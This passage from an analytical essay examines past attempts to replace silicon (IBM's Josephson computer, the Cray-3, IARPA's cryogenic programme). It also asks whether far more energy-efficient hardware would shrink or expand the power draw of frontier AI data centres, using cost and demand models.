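Premise 5 is that a new substrate would resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter. The earlier ones, such as transistors, microprocessors and accelerators, all succeeded. Manufacturers could make them cheaply in quantity, programmers could adapt existing methods to them, and they kept improving for years. A substrate that saved energy but lacked these traits would never have reached a leading machine, so it would not appear in the record of those machines. At least three such candidates had a serious trial.

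### IBM's Josephson computer

Some metals become superconductors near absolute zero, meaning they lose all electrical resistance. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by an insulating layer a few atoms thick. Electrons cross the layer without any voltage until the current exceeds a critical level, when a voltage of about three millivolts appears. The junction can therefore act as a switch that is very fast and uses little energy.

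IBM had tried superconducting switches before the Josephson project. By the end of 1956, about 100 people there were working on the cryotron, a switch made of two superconducting wires, partly to improve SAGE. IBM gave it up in 1965. According to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016), the Josephson project began at about that time with one researcher, Juri Matisoo, who used equipment left over from the cryotron. By the early 1980s it had about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. The National Security Agency (NSA), which hoped to break Soviet codes faster, paid about a quarter. Mody puts the total cost at about $250 million in today's dollars.

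In 1980 an IBM committee compared Josephson chips with the silicon bipolar chips it expected over the next 15 years. It estimated that a Josephson chip could one day be three to six times as fast for the same power. A task force then voted 12 to 3 to cancel IBM's Josephson project, but the company's research director gave it two more years under a new manager, Joseph Logue.

IBM planned to build a small prototype computer but instead built a model of its slowest signal path, spread over three chips (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012, *Superconductivity at IBM*). The path ran at a cycle time of 3.7 nanoseconds. The cache memory wasn't ready, so the engineers used a long wire in its place, which delayed the signal by one nanosecond. For comparison, the Cray-2, a complete silicon machine that customers could buy in 1985, had a cycle time of 4.1 nanoseconds.

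Critics had doubted that anyone could make such thin insulating layers consistently, but a development line in East Fishkill, New York, largely managed it by mid-1983. Three other problems remained:

- **Memory.** The computer needed a 4-kilobit cache chip that responded within a nanosecond. Teams in New York and Zurich never got a robust design.
- **Resetting.** A gate that had switched stayed on until the power supply reversed at the end of the cycle. If the supply reversed too quickly, the gate sometimes failed to reset. This made a cycle much below one nanosecond impractical.
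- **Shrinking.** Heat can switch a junction by accident, so its critical current had to stay above about 100 microamperes. The superconductor fixes the voltage. Power per junction therefore stays the same when the junction shrinks, and dividing every dimension by k multiplies heat per unit area by k². Under Dennard's rules, silicon's heat per unit area stayed level.

By September 1983, IBM expected Josephson technology to be only about three times as fast as silicon when it reached the market, and expected that lead to shrink afterward, so it cancelled the project. Logue had blamed bad management for much of the trouble. Bad management may have caused problems in the early years, but a Japanese government project that ran until 1989 ended with the same conclusion as IBM's.

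A threefold lead in speed would have lowered the price per operation only if the chips and their refrigerator cost less than three times as much as silicon. That seems unlikely, because IBM would have had to recover the cost of a separate manufacturing technology from a small number of large computers.

### The Cray-3

Seymour Cray's next attempt used gallium arsenide, a semiconductor in which electrons move several times faster than in silicon. He wanted a machine ten times as fast as the Cray-2. According to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*, he would not join the trend towards many slower processors. When Cray Research decided not to fund the work, the project became a separate company, Cray Computer Corporation, in 1989.

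The full Cray-3 design had 16 processors in a cube about a foot across. The Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section* gives a speed of 15 gigaflop/s, a clock of 474 megahertz and a price of $30 million. According to the museum, the machine was hard to manufacture, and Cray had to invest in the company that made the chips. Cray Computer built four prototypes and lent one, with four processors, to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). That machine ran simulations of the atmosphere and ocean there from October 1993 and drew 90 kilowatts, according to NCAR's *Cray Computer Corporation*.

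The Cray-3's hardware worked. Four of its processors had about twice the peak speed of a four-processor Cray-2 and used less than half the power. But energy efficiency had risen about 4.3-fold in eight years, or about 20 percent a year, while the leading machines of the period were gaining 40 percent a year. Silicon also caught up in speed, and Cray Research's T90 of 1995, which used silicon bipolar chips, had a clock of about 450 megahertz.

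Price was a bigger problem. The Cray-3 cost $30 million for 15 gigaflop/s, or $2 million per gigaflop/s, while ASCI Red, which the US government agreed to buy in 1995, cost about $31,000 per gigaflop/s of peak speed. Nobody bought a Cray-3, and the company filed for bankruptcy in March 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) also blamed technical and financial troubles and the fall in government spending on supercomputers after the Cold War. Gallium arsenide made the machine harder to build without making it cheaper per operation, but it was not the only cause of the failure, since a silicon machine with a few fast processors would have faced the same competition from microprocessors.

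### The cryogenic computing programme

Interest in superconductors returned when the power consumption of large machines became a problem. By then physicists had a better kind of Josephson circuit, single-flux-quantum logic, which represents a bit as a pulse of about one millivolt lasting two picoseconds. Its gates reset without the power supply having to reverse, which removes a problem the older circuits had.

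The circuits still have to run at about 4 kelvin. Thermodynamics sets the least work needed to pump heat from there to room temperature, at about 300 kelvin:

(300 − 4) / 4 = 74 watts per watt of heat removed

Real refrigerators need 200 to 300 watts or more to remove each watt of heat. *Superconducting Computing* (Eardley, Garwin and colleagues, 2012), a report to the NSA by the JASON group of scientific advisers, used 300. A superconducting switch uses about 0.1 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule), or 30 with cooling. A switch in the silicon chips of the day used 100, but the industry projected 18 for a later generation, so silicon would overtake superconductors on switching energy alone. Superconductors kept a large advantage in moving data. Sending a bit one millimetre took 100,000 attojoules in silicon and less than 1,000 in a superconductor, even with cooling.

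The JASON group advised against building a petascale superconducting machine and thought the technology unlikely to beat silicon within a decade. One of its members, Richard Garwin, had set up IBM's cryotron programme in 1956. Despite JASON's advice, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its Cryogenic Computing Complexity programme in 2013. IARPA's *Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3) Program* describes a five-year plan that would end with a small working computer. Nextgov's *IARPA awards contracts for supercomputer development* (2014) reported that teams led by IBM, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman won the first contracts in December 2014.

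The case for the programme came largely from Holmes, Ripple and Manheimer (2013). In *Energy-Efficient Superconducting Computing*, they calculated power budgets for machines of one to a thousand petaflop/s, cooled by commercial refrigerators. They thought such machines could compete only if every component, including cold memory, met its targets. Manheimer, who ran the IARPA programme, reported one of their results, a machine as fast as Jaguar on 25 kilowatts, in the NSA's magazine The Next Wave. The other two designs in the table come from Manheimer's slides for a 2016 talk, in NIST's *National Strategic Computing Initiative Seminar Program*, and from an article in R&D World, and both include cooling.

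| Speed | Superconducting design | Silicon, as compared at the time | Silicon in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 petaflop/s | 25 kW | 7 MW (Jaguar) | 24 kW |
| 20 petaflop/s | 80 kW | 9.3 MW (at Titan's efficiency) | 270 kW |
| 1 exaflop/s | 2 MW | 200 MW (projected) | 15.8 MW (JUPITER) |

The first two figures in the last column assume the efficiency of KAIROS, the current record holder. Most of the silicon figures leave out cooling, which would add roughly a tenth to a third to them.

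The 80-kilowatt design shows how tight the budgets were. If a refrigerator needs 300 watts for each watt it removes, the cold part of the machine may give off only

80,000 / 301 = about 270 watts

Spread over 20 petaflop/s, that is 13 femtojoules per operation. At the JASON group's figure of 0.4 attojoules per gate, each operation could switch about 33,000 gates, including those needed for memory and control as well as arithmetic. Refrigeration raises the total to 4 picojoules per operation, or 250 gigaflop/s per watt, which was about 117 times Titan's efficiency but is only 3.4 times that of the existing machine KAIROS.

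The hardware was far less advanced than these designs required. According to Manheimer's slides, working test chips had 144,000 junctions, about four orders of magnitude behind silicon. No commercial factory could make the circuits, so IARPA relied on a laboratory at MIT. The memory target for the end of the first phase was a 1,024-bit chip, a quarter of the capacity IBM had failed to reach in 1983. According to Communications of the ACM, the programme ended in 2018, after IARPA had lowered its aims. It seems not to have produced the planned computer.

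Superconducting logic was also unlikely to lower the price per operation. The JASON group expected it always to need more chip area than silicon, and area accounts for much of a chip's cost, though faster clocks could offset some of this. An earlier NSA assessment had concluded that development would need about $100 million a year of government money, because private demand would be too small to fund it. Without that demand, a few government buyers would also have had to pay for the design and the factories.

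### A moving target, and memory

If a new technology starts with an advantage A over silicon, silicon improves by a factor r each year, and development takes T years, then the advantage that remains is

A / r^T

The energy efficiency of top-ranked supercomputers has improved by an average of 1.42-fold a year since 1976. At that rate, a rival to silicon that starts with a hundredfold advantage in efficiency has only a threefold advantage after ten years, unless it improves too. Sales paid for silicon's improvements, while the rival's depended on a sponsor.

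This obstacle is smaller now for scientific machines. If the 64-bit efficiency record keeps rising at its recent slow pace, a hundredfold advantage would still be more than sixtyfold after a decade. AI chips are improving faster, and at the rate of 1.34-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for AI supercomputers, the same advantage would shrink to about fivefold.

Memory is a more stubborn problem because part of it is physical. A superconducting memory cell stores a bit as a current circling in a loop. The current I and the loop's inductance L have to satisfy

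L × I ≥ 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds

The number on the right is the flux quantum, a constant of nature. At 100 microamperes the loop needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries, and so a radius of about three micrometres. A smaller current needs a larger inductance. Eardley and colleagues give the area of a whole cell as about 200 square micrometres, compared with 0.01 for ordinary memory. Even if engineers shrank the cell to one square micrometre, a petabyte would need about 10,000 square metres of chips. Magnetic memory cells, which IARPA's programme was developing, might avoid the limit, but writing data to them was slow.

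### Superconducting and optical processors since 2025

Many of the measured results are still for small circuits. Imec's slides in SEMI (2021) show a circuit with 1,600 devices that draws 2.5 microwatts at 12 gigahertz, and list an exaflop/s in a single system among the intended uses. Imec later estimated in *The need for sustainable hardware* that a stack of 100 superconducting boards could reach 20 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The newsletter fafi25 gives the stack's power as about 500 kilowatts. About 20,000 H100s have the same peak speed and would need roughly 28 megawatts at a data centre, more than fifty times the power projected for the stack.

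Superconducting logic saves less energy in models that include memory. *Zeptojoule Computing*, a set of thesis slides from MIT, models an AI accelerator with superconducting logic and finds that it would still use a fifth of the energy of the same design in silicon, because most of that energy goes to fetching data from main memory. Researchers also have not settled on a basic circuit. Holmes (2026), first author on the 2013 power budgets, lists many competing kinds of superconducting logic and says the field is still searching for a winning combination.

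Imec's approach addresses price more directly than the earlier projects did. Its circuits are designed for standard 300-millimetre wafers and existing factory processes, so it might not need a separate production line, as IBM did. The larger devices and the refrigerator would still raise the price, and nobody can say which effect would be larger until someone makes processors in quantity.

Optical processors, which multiply numbers by passing light through a chip, have been built into complete working systems. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported one that ran ordinary AI models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. An H100 from 2022 performs more operations per watt, so the optical processor saved no energy, and Lightmatter would still have to show that it could be cheaper.

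### What saving energy alone was worth

Supercomputer buyers had little reason to switch to a new kind of hardware if it only saved energy. Given Frontier's electricity costs, hardware that used no electricity would have been worth at most 18 percent more per operation, and for Titan the limit was about 42 percent. A superconducting machine that cost twice as much per operation would have been a worse buy than a silicon one, even if it had met every energy target.

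This is a partial defense of premise 5. The argument is about a substrate that has replaced today's chips, and a substrate that raised the price per operation would probably not have replaced them. A buyer might still pay much more for efficient hardware at a site that can't get more power at any reasonable price.

But a substrate can win on price per operation and still save far more energy than money. Transistors did, and the largest machines then drew less power. If the 80-kilowatt design had worked and had cost the same as Titan, a would have been about 1.1 and e about 117. With an unchanged budget, g × a / e would have been about 0.01, and the leading machine would have fitted in 19 square metres, including its refrigerator.

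## Does the government record predict what frontier AI would do with new hardware?

A developer with far more efficient hardware could do more computing or use less power. Its choice would depend on what stops it from buying more computing today, which could be a shortage of money, electricity or uses for it. Government laboratories faced the same limits, so their record is some guide. But they had less to gain from a larger machine than an AI company does, and they got their money in a very different way.

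### A 1,000-megawatt site

Suppose the computers at one site draw 1,000 megawatts, about as much as those at the largest AI sites in late 2026. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites of at least a gigawatt were due to open during the year. Suppose also that a new substrate needs one hundredth of the energy per operation, including memory, networking and any refrigeration, so e is 100 in the power formula. By Epoch AI's cost model, the site's present hardware cost about $26 billion.

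| What limits the buyer | New price per operation | Speed | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | unchanged | same as before | 10 MW | $26 billion |
| Money | one tenth | 10 times | 100 MW | $26 billion |
| Money | one hundredth | 100 times | 1,000 MW | $26 billion |
| Electricity | unchanged | 100 times | 1,000 MW | $2.6 trillion |
| Electricity | one tenth | 100 times | 1,000 MW | $260 billion |
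| Electricity | one hundredth | 100 times | 1,000 MW | $26 billion |
| Need for computing | any of these | same as before | 10 MW | $26 billion or less |

The change from the IBM 709 to the 7090 resembles the cases where money is the limit and price improves less than efficiency. The change from the Cray-2 to ASCI Red is closer to the case where price and efficiency improve equally. Titan is the closest match for a buyer short of electricity, because Jaguar's electrical supply limited how much power Titan could draw.

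The top-ranked machines include no example of a buyer whose need for computing stayed fixed, because a buyer content with its present speed soon loses first place. Los Alamos came closest to this case when it replaced Trinity with Crossroads, which was much cheaper but still somewhat faster.

Even at 10 megawatts, the site would draw more power than Titan did, so it stays facility-sized in the weak sense in every case, but in the strong sense only where power returns to 1,000 megawatts.

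The example is more extreme than any single step in the historical record. Even the change from tubes to transistors improved efficiency only about twentyfold. A hundredfold gain for a whole site would also require changing much more than the main chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts GPUs at about 40 percent of the power in AI data centres. If the new hardware replaced only the GPUs, the site would still need around 600 megawatts, or somewhat less once its cooling load fell.

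### Money or electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI site. Epoch AI estimates that a typical gigawatt site costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including the cost of the hardware spread over its life. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that computers draw 71 percent of their capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. Electricity then costs about $0.6 million per megawatt per year, or 7 percent of the total. More efficient hardware would also need smaller cooling and power systems, but even hardware that needed no electricity and no building would be worth only about a third more per operation.

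That calculation assumes a company can buy as much electricity as it wants. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* says the main obstacle is connecting data centres and power plants to the grid. The median wait to connect a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a severe near-term shortage of supply. In their 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint on growth. If the trends they measured continued, the leading cluster would need about 9 gigawatts by 2030.

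Others at Epoch AI think people exaggerate the difficulty of supplying enough power. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that a company able to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. Companies could also train one model across several sites joined by fibre-optic cable, so no single site would need 9 gigawatts.

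Sources also disagree about money. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the case of Anthropic to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the project. Much of that debt depends on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic installs more of Google's chips. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt for the chips, and investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on that part. They wanted 8.5 percent on a riskier part without the guarantee.

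Much of this disagreement is about how soon sites can open. If hardware became a hundred times more efficient, a company that is short of electricity today would have a hundred times as much as its present computing needs. Unless the price of computing also fell a long way, the company would run out of money before it could use that electricity. To fill the site again, the increase in its budget multiplied by the improvement in price would have to reach 100, so a company that quadrupled its budget would need a 25-fold fall in price. At an unchanged price, it would need $2.6 trillion for one site, while Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. A shortage of electricity today is therefore weak evidence that companies would use all their electricity after a change of substrate.

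### The leader's reason to keep spending

People who expect the pattern to continue point to competition. If rivals can buy the same new hardware, a leader that keeps its old speed to save money will soon lose its lead. Putting the whole gain into speed would let the leader build models that nobody else can.

Pilz and colleagues set out a general version of this argument in their 2023 paper on compute efficiency. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet afford to train a model with some new capability. As computing gets cheaper, the large investor can afford it first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the others still can't afford. The large investor stays ahead even if nobody's budget grows, provided that more performance remains useful. In practice the largest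 investors have also raised their spending fastest, which widens their lead.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) partly supports the 2023 argument, agreeing that old capabilities spread and that leaders must keep spending. It finds that lasting leadership is unlikely without rapidly growing computing resources, and that the computing developers need to reach a given capability varies by up to 61-fold. Developers' private techniques matter less for staying far ahead at the frontier than for fitting existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models.

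Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, disagree about how long the lead would last. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Their measure of performance is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It depends on the amount of training computation C:

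loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing can reduce the loss below 1.7, and a hundredfold increase in computing would halve a model's distance from that floor. As both developers approach it, the richer one has less room to stay ahead. With these numbers, the gap is widest after a little over three years and then closes. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that this applies when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since such models can go beyond imitating human text.

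Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by a team that includes all three earlier authors, show that the answer depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the gap eventually closes. On measures without a limit, it can persist or grow. One example is the length of task a model can finish. If each step fails with a small probability ε, the number of steps n that the model completes with probability q is

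n ≈ −ln q / ε

If a model's failure rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the length of task it finishes half the time doubles, from about 69 steps to 138. By their estimate, halving the error takes about 90 times as much training computation, close to the hundredfold gain in the example. A customer who wants short answers would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants long tasks done without supervision might pay a lot for it. Frontier developers increasingly sell this longer, unsupervised work, which gives them a reason to keep buying computing power.

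### Why savings from software are a poor guide to power

Better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing needed for a given level of AI performance, but the largest sites have not shrunk. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* describes how R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, led some people to doubt that AI would still need huge data centres. R1 was comparable to leading models but had taken far less computing. Since then, the record for IT power at one site has still more than doubled each year. Ostrovsky likewise finds that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings from better software and hardware. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times more efficient, companies would put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use.

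This is good evidence about budgets and supports Amodei's claim that companies spend their savings on better models, but it is much weaker evidence about power. An algorithm that needs half as many operations halves both the cost and the energy of a calculation. A company that spends the same amount as before still buys the same number of the same chips, which draw the same power. New hardware can cut energy a hundredfold while the price stays the same. A company can then put its whole budget into computing and still end up with a 10-megawatt site.

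The access effect in the 2023 paper also depends on price. If the price stayed the same, the old site's capability would still cost $26 billion, so few new developers could afford it. However, it would fit into a 10-megawatt building that inspectors might overlook. If the price fell a hundredfold, the same capability would cost $260 million, which many companies and governments could afford. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better algorithms could have a similar result, eventually letting someone train a dangerous model on a small cluster that nobody monitors.

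### Reasons to expect more growth than the record suggests

Agencies used efficiency gains to get more computing instead of spending less, partly because they had little reason to return money budgeted for a computer. Companies can cut spending within months or use the money for something else, so they lack part of what made government buyers predictable. But a larger machine can bring a company more revenue, which it can use to buy the next one.

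So far companies have increased their spending far faster than agencies did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the price of the leading American supercomputers rose by an average of 5.6 percent a year in constant dollars. If the developer in the example quadrupled its budget when the new hardware arrived, its power use would fall to 40 megawatts at an unchanged price, fall to 400 megawatts at a tenth of the price, and rise to 4,000 megawatts at a hundredth of the price.

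Such growth cannot continue for long, because the industry's spending is already large. Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue has to keep pace with spending, and that if it falls behind, the gap in computing between leaders and others may shrink. So far revenue has grown quickly. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

Rivalry is another reason to expect higher spending. The 2023 paper points out that a small advantage can be worth a great deal where customers care only about who is best, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. There, a leader may keep buying computing long after the improvement has become too small for most users to notice. But governments had rivals too, and the computer that the US Air Force planned as SAGE's replacement still drew less power. Rivalry can raise a budget and still not keep power use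 from falling, if new hardware cuts energy use much more than price.

AI companies also have customers waiting. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages. How much more they would buy at a lower price is harder to say. Suppose that when the price falls by a factor of a, users buy a^s times as much computing. Then

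new power = 1,000 megawatts × a^s / e

If price and energy both fall a hundredfold, power drops from 1,000 megawatts to 10 when s is 0 and to 100 when s is 0.5. Power stays at 1,000 megawatts when s is 1, and would rise if s were above 1.

*State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) handled by OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. It finds that demand overall responds only weakly to price, which suggests a low value of s. But people found so many new uses for some very cheap models that total consumption rose. Better models also tend to cost more, and many users choose them anyway, which makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is. The study is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if all models became a hundred times cheaper.

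A company with many sites might also combine them. If it owned ten sites like the one in the example and bought the same amount of computing again at an unchanged price, the new hardware would draw a total of 100 megawatts. If the company put it all in one building, its largest site would be ten times as large as the table suggests. Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, so hardware that used a hundredth of the energy could do all that computing with 300 megawatts. Companies would probably still spread some of it out, to protect against failures and to answer users quickly.

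### Reasons to expect less

Large AI sites already cause problems for their neighbours and the grid. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant, in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in several mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, though some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. More efficient hardware would let companies avoid these problems by building smaller sites.

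*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, replies that data centres don't inevitably raise household bills. It recommends making it easier for every kind of project to connect to the grid, rather than restricting data centres. But the developer in the example has already been through most of this trouble. It has a 1,000-megawatt connection that others would wait years for, and leaving it unused would waste something valuable. Local opposition is therefore a better reason to expect fewer new giant sites than to expect companies to leave existing ones half empty.

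Investment could also fall. Axios notes that AI companies have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so they lose money if they buy too much. The new hardware might itself cause a fall. Investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt, secured partly by the chips it will buy, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Hardware that did the same work for much less money would reduce the chips' value, but Anthropic would still owe the lease payments. Broadcom's guarantee protects most of the lenders, and growing revenue would help Anthropic pay, but the payments would still leave it less to spend on new hardware.

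Demand can also grow more slowly than efficiency. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites figures that the work done by the world's data centres rose by 340 percent between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use rose by only 20 to 70 percent. These data centres mostly handled ordinary computing, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier training. They do show that a large, competitive commercial industry can meet most of its growth in demand through efficiency.

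Demand for computing power in chess may be close to its limit. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a cheap phone can now defeat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat human players has no reason to buy a larger computer. Companies may stop increasing their computing if the most valuable uses of AI turn out to be like chess, but the limit may be far away if customers keep paying for longer and harder tasks.

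### The first years and the tenth year

The first units of a new kind of hardware would probably be scarce and expensive. If they cost twice as much per operation as today's chips, $26 billion would buy half the speed it buys now, running on 5 megawatts. Most companies would keep buying the old chips, and only those with no other way to get more power would have much reason to switch.

Existing sites would not shrink at once either. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, distinguishes software improvements, which apply to all the computers a company owns, from hardware improvements, which apply only to new ones. Old chips are also cheap to keep running once a company has paid for them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the running costs of a gigawatt site at $0.9 billion a year, about a tenth of its total annual cost. Replacing the old chips would therefore save money only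 if the total cost of new ones, per operation, were less than about a tenth of that of the old ones. A company short of electricity might replace them much sooner, because the new chips would do a hundred times as much computing with the same power.

In the first few years, the largest machines built on new hardware might draw only a few megawatts while the largest sites still drew a gigawatt. After the change to transistors, SAGE's tube computers likewise kept running for two decades. A new machine's power draw can also rise quickly after it starts running, as BlueGene/L's did during its expansion.

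The record gives two very different answers for the level a decade later. After the falls in power since 2002, the largest machines regained their earlier level within about seven years. After the change from tubes to transistors, they took about four decades. The size of the fall and the rate of growth help explain the difference:

years to recover = ln(old power / new power) / ln(yearly growth in power)

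Suppose power in the example fell to 10 megawatts. If it then doubled every year, as it did for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, it would return to 1,000 megawatts after 6.6 years. If it grew 12 percent a year, as it has for the top-ranked supercomputers since 1976, that would take 41 years. If power fell only to 100 megawatts, it would take 3.3 years at the faster rate and 20 years at the slower one.

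The faster recovery from 10 megawatts is hard to believe if larger budgets alone have to produce it, since one site's hardware would again cost $2.6 trillion. Mass production could help by making the new substrate cheaper. If price per operation fell tenfold over the decade while energy per operation stayed the same, a tenfold increase in budget would be enough. If energy per operation kept falling, price per operation would have to fall further by the same factor.

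At 100 megawatts, the price has already fallen tenfold. Returning to 1,000 megawatts would cost $260 billion without any further improvement. Pilz and colleagues already project that the leading AI cluster of 2030 will cost $200 billion.
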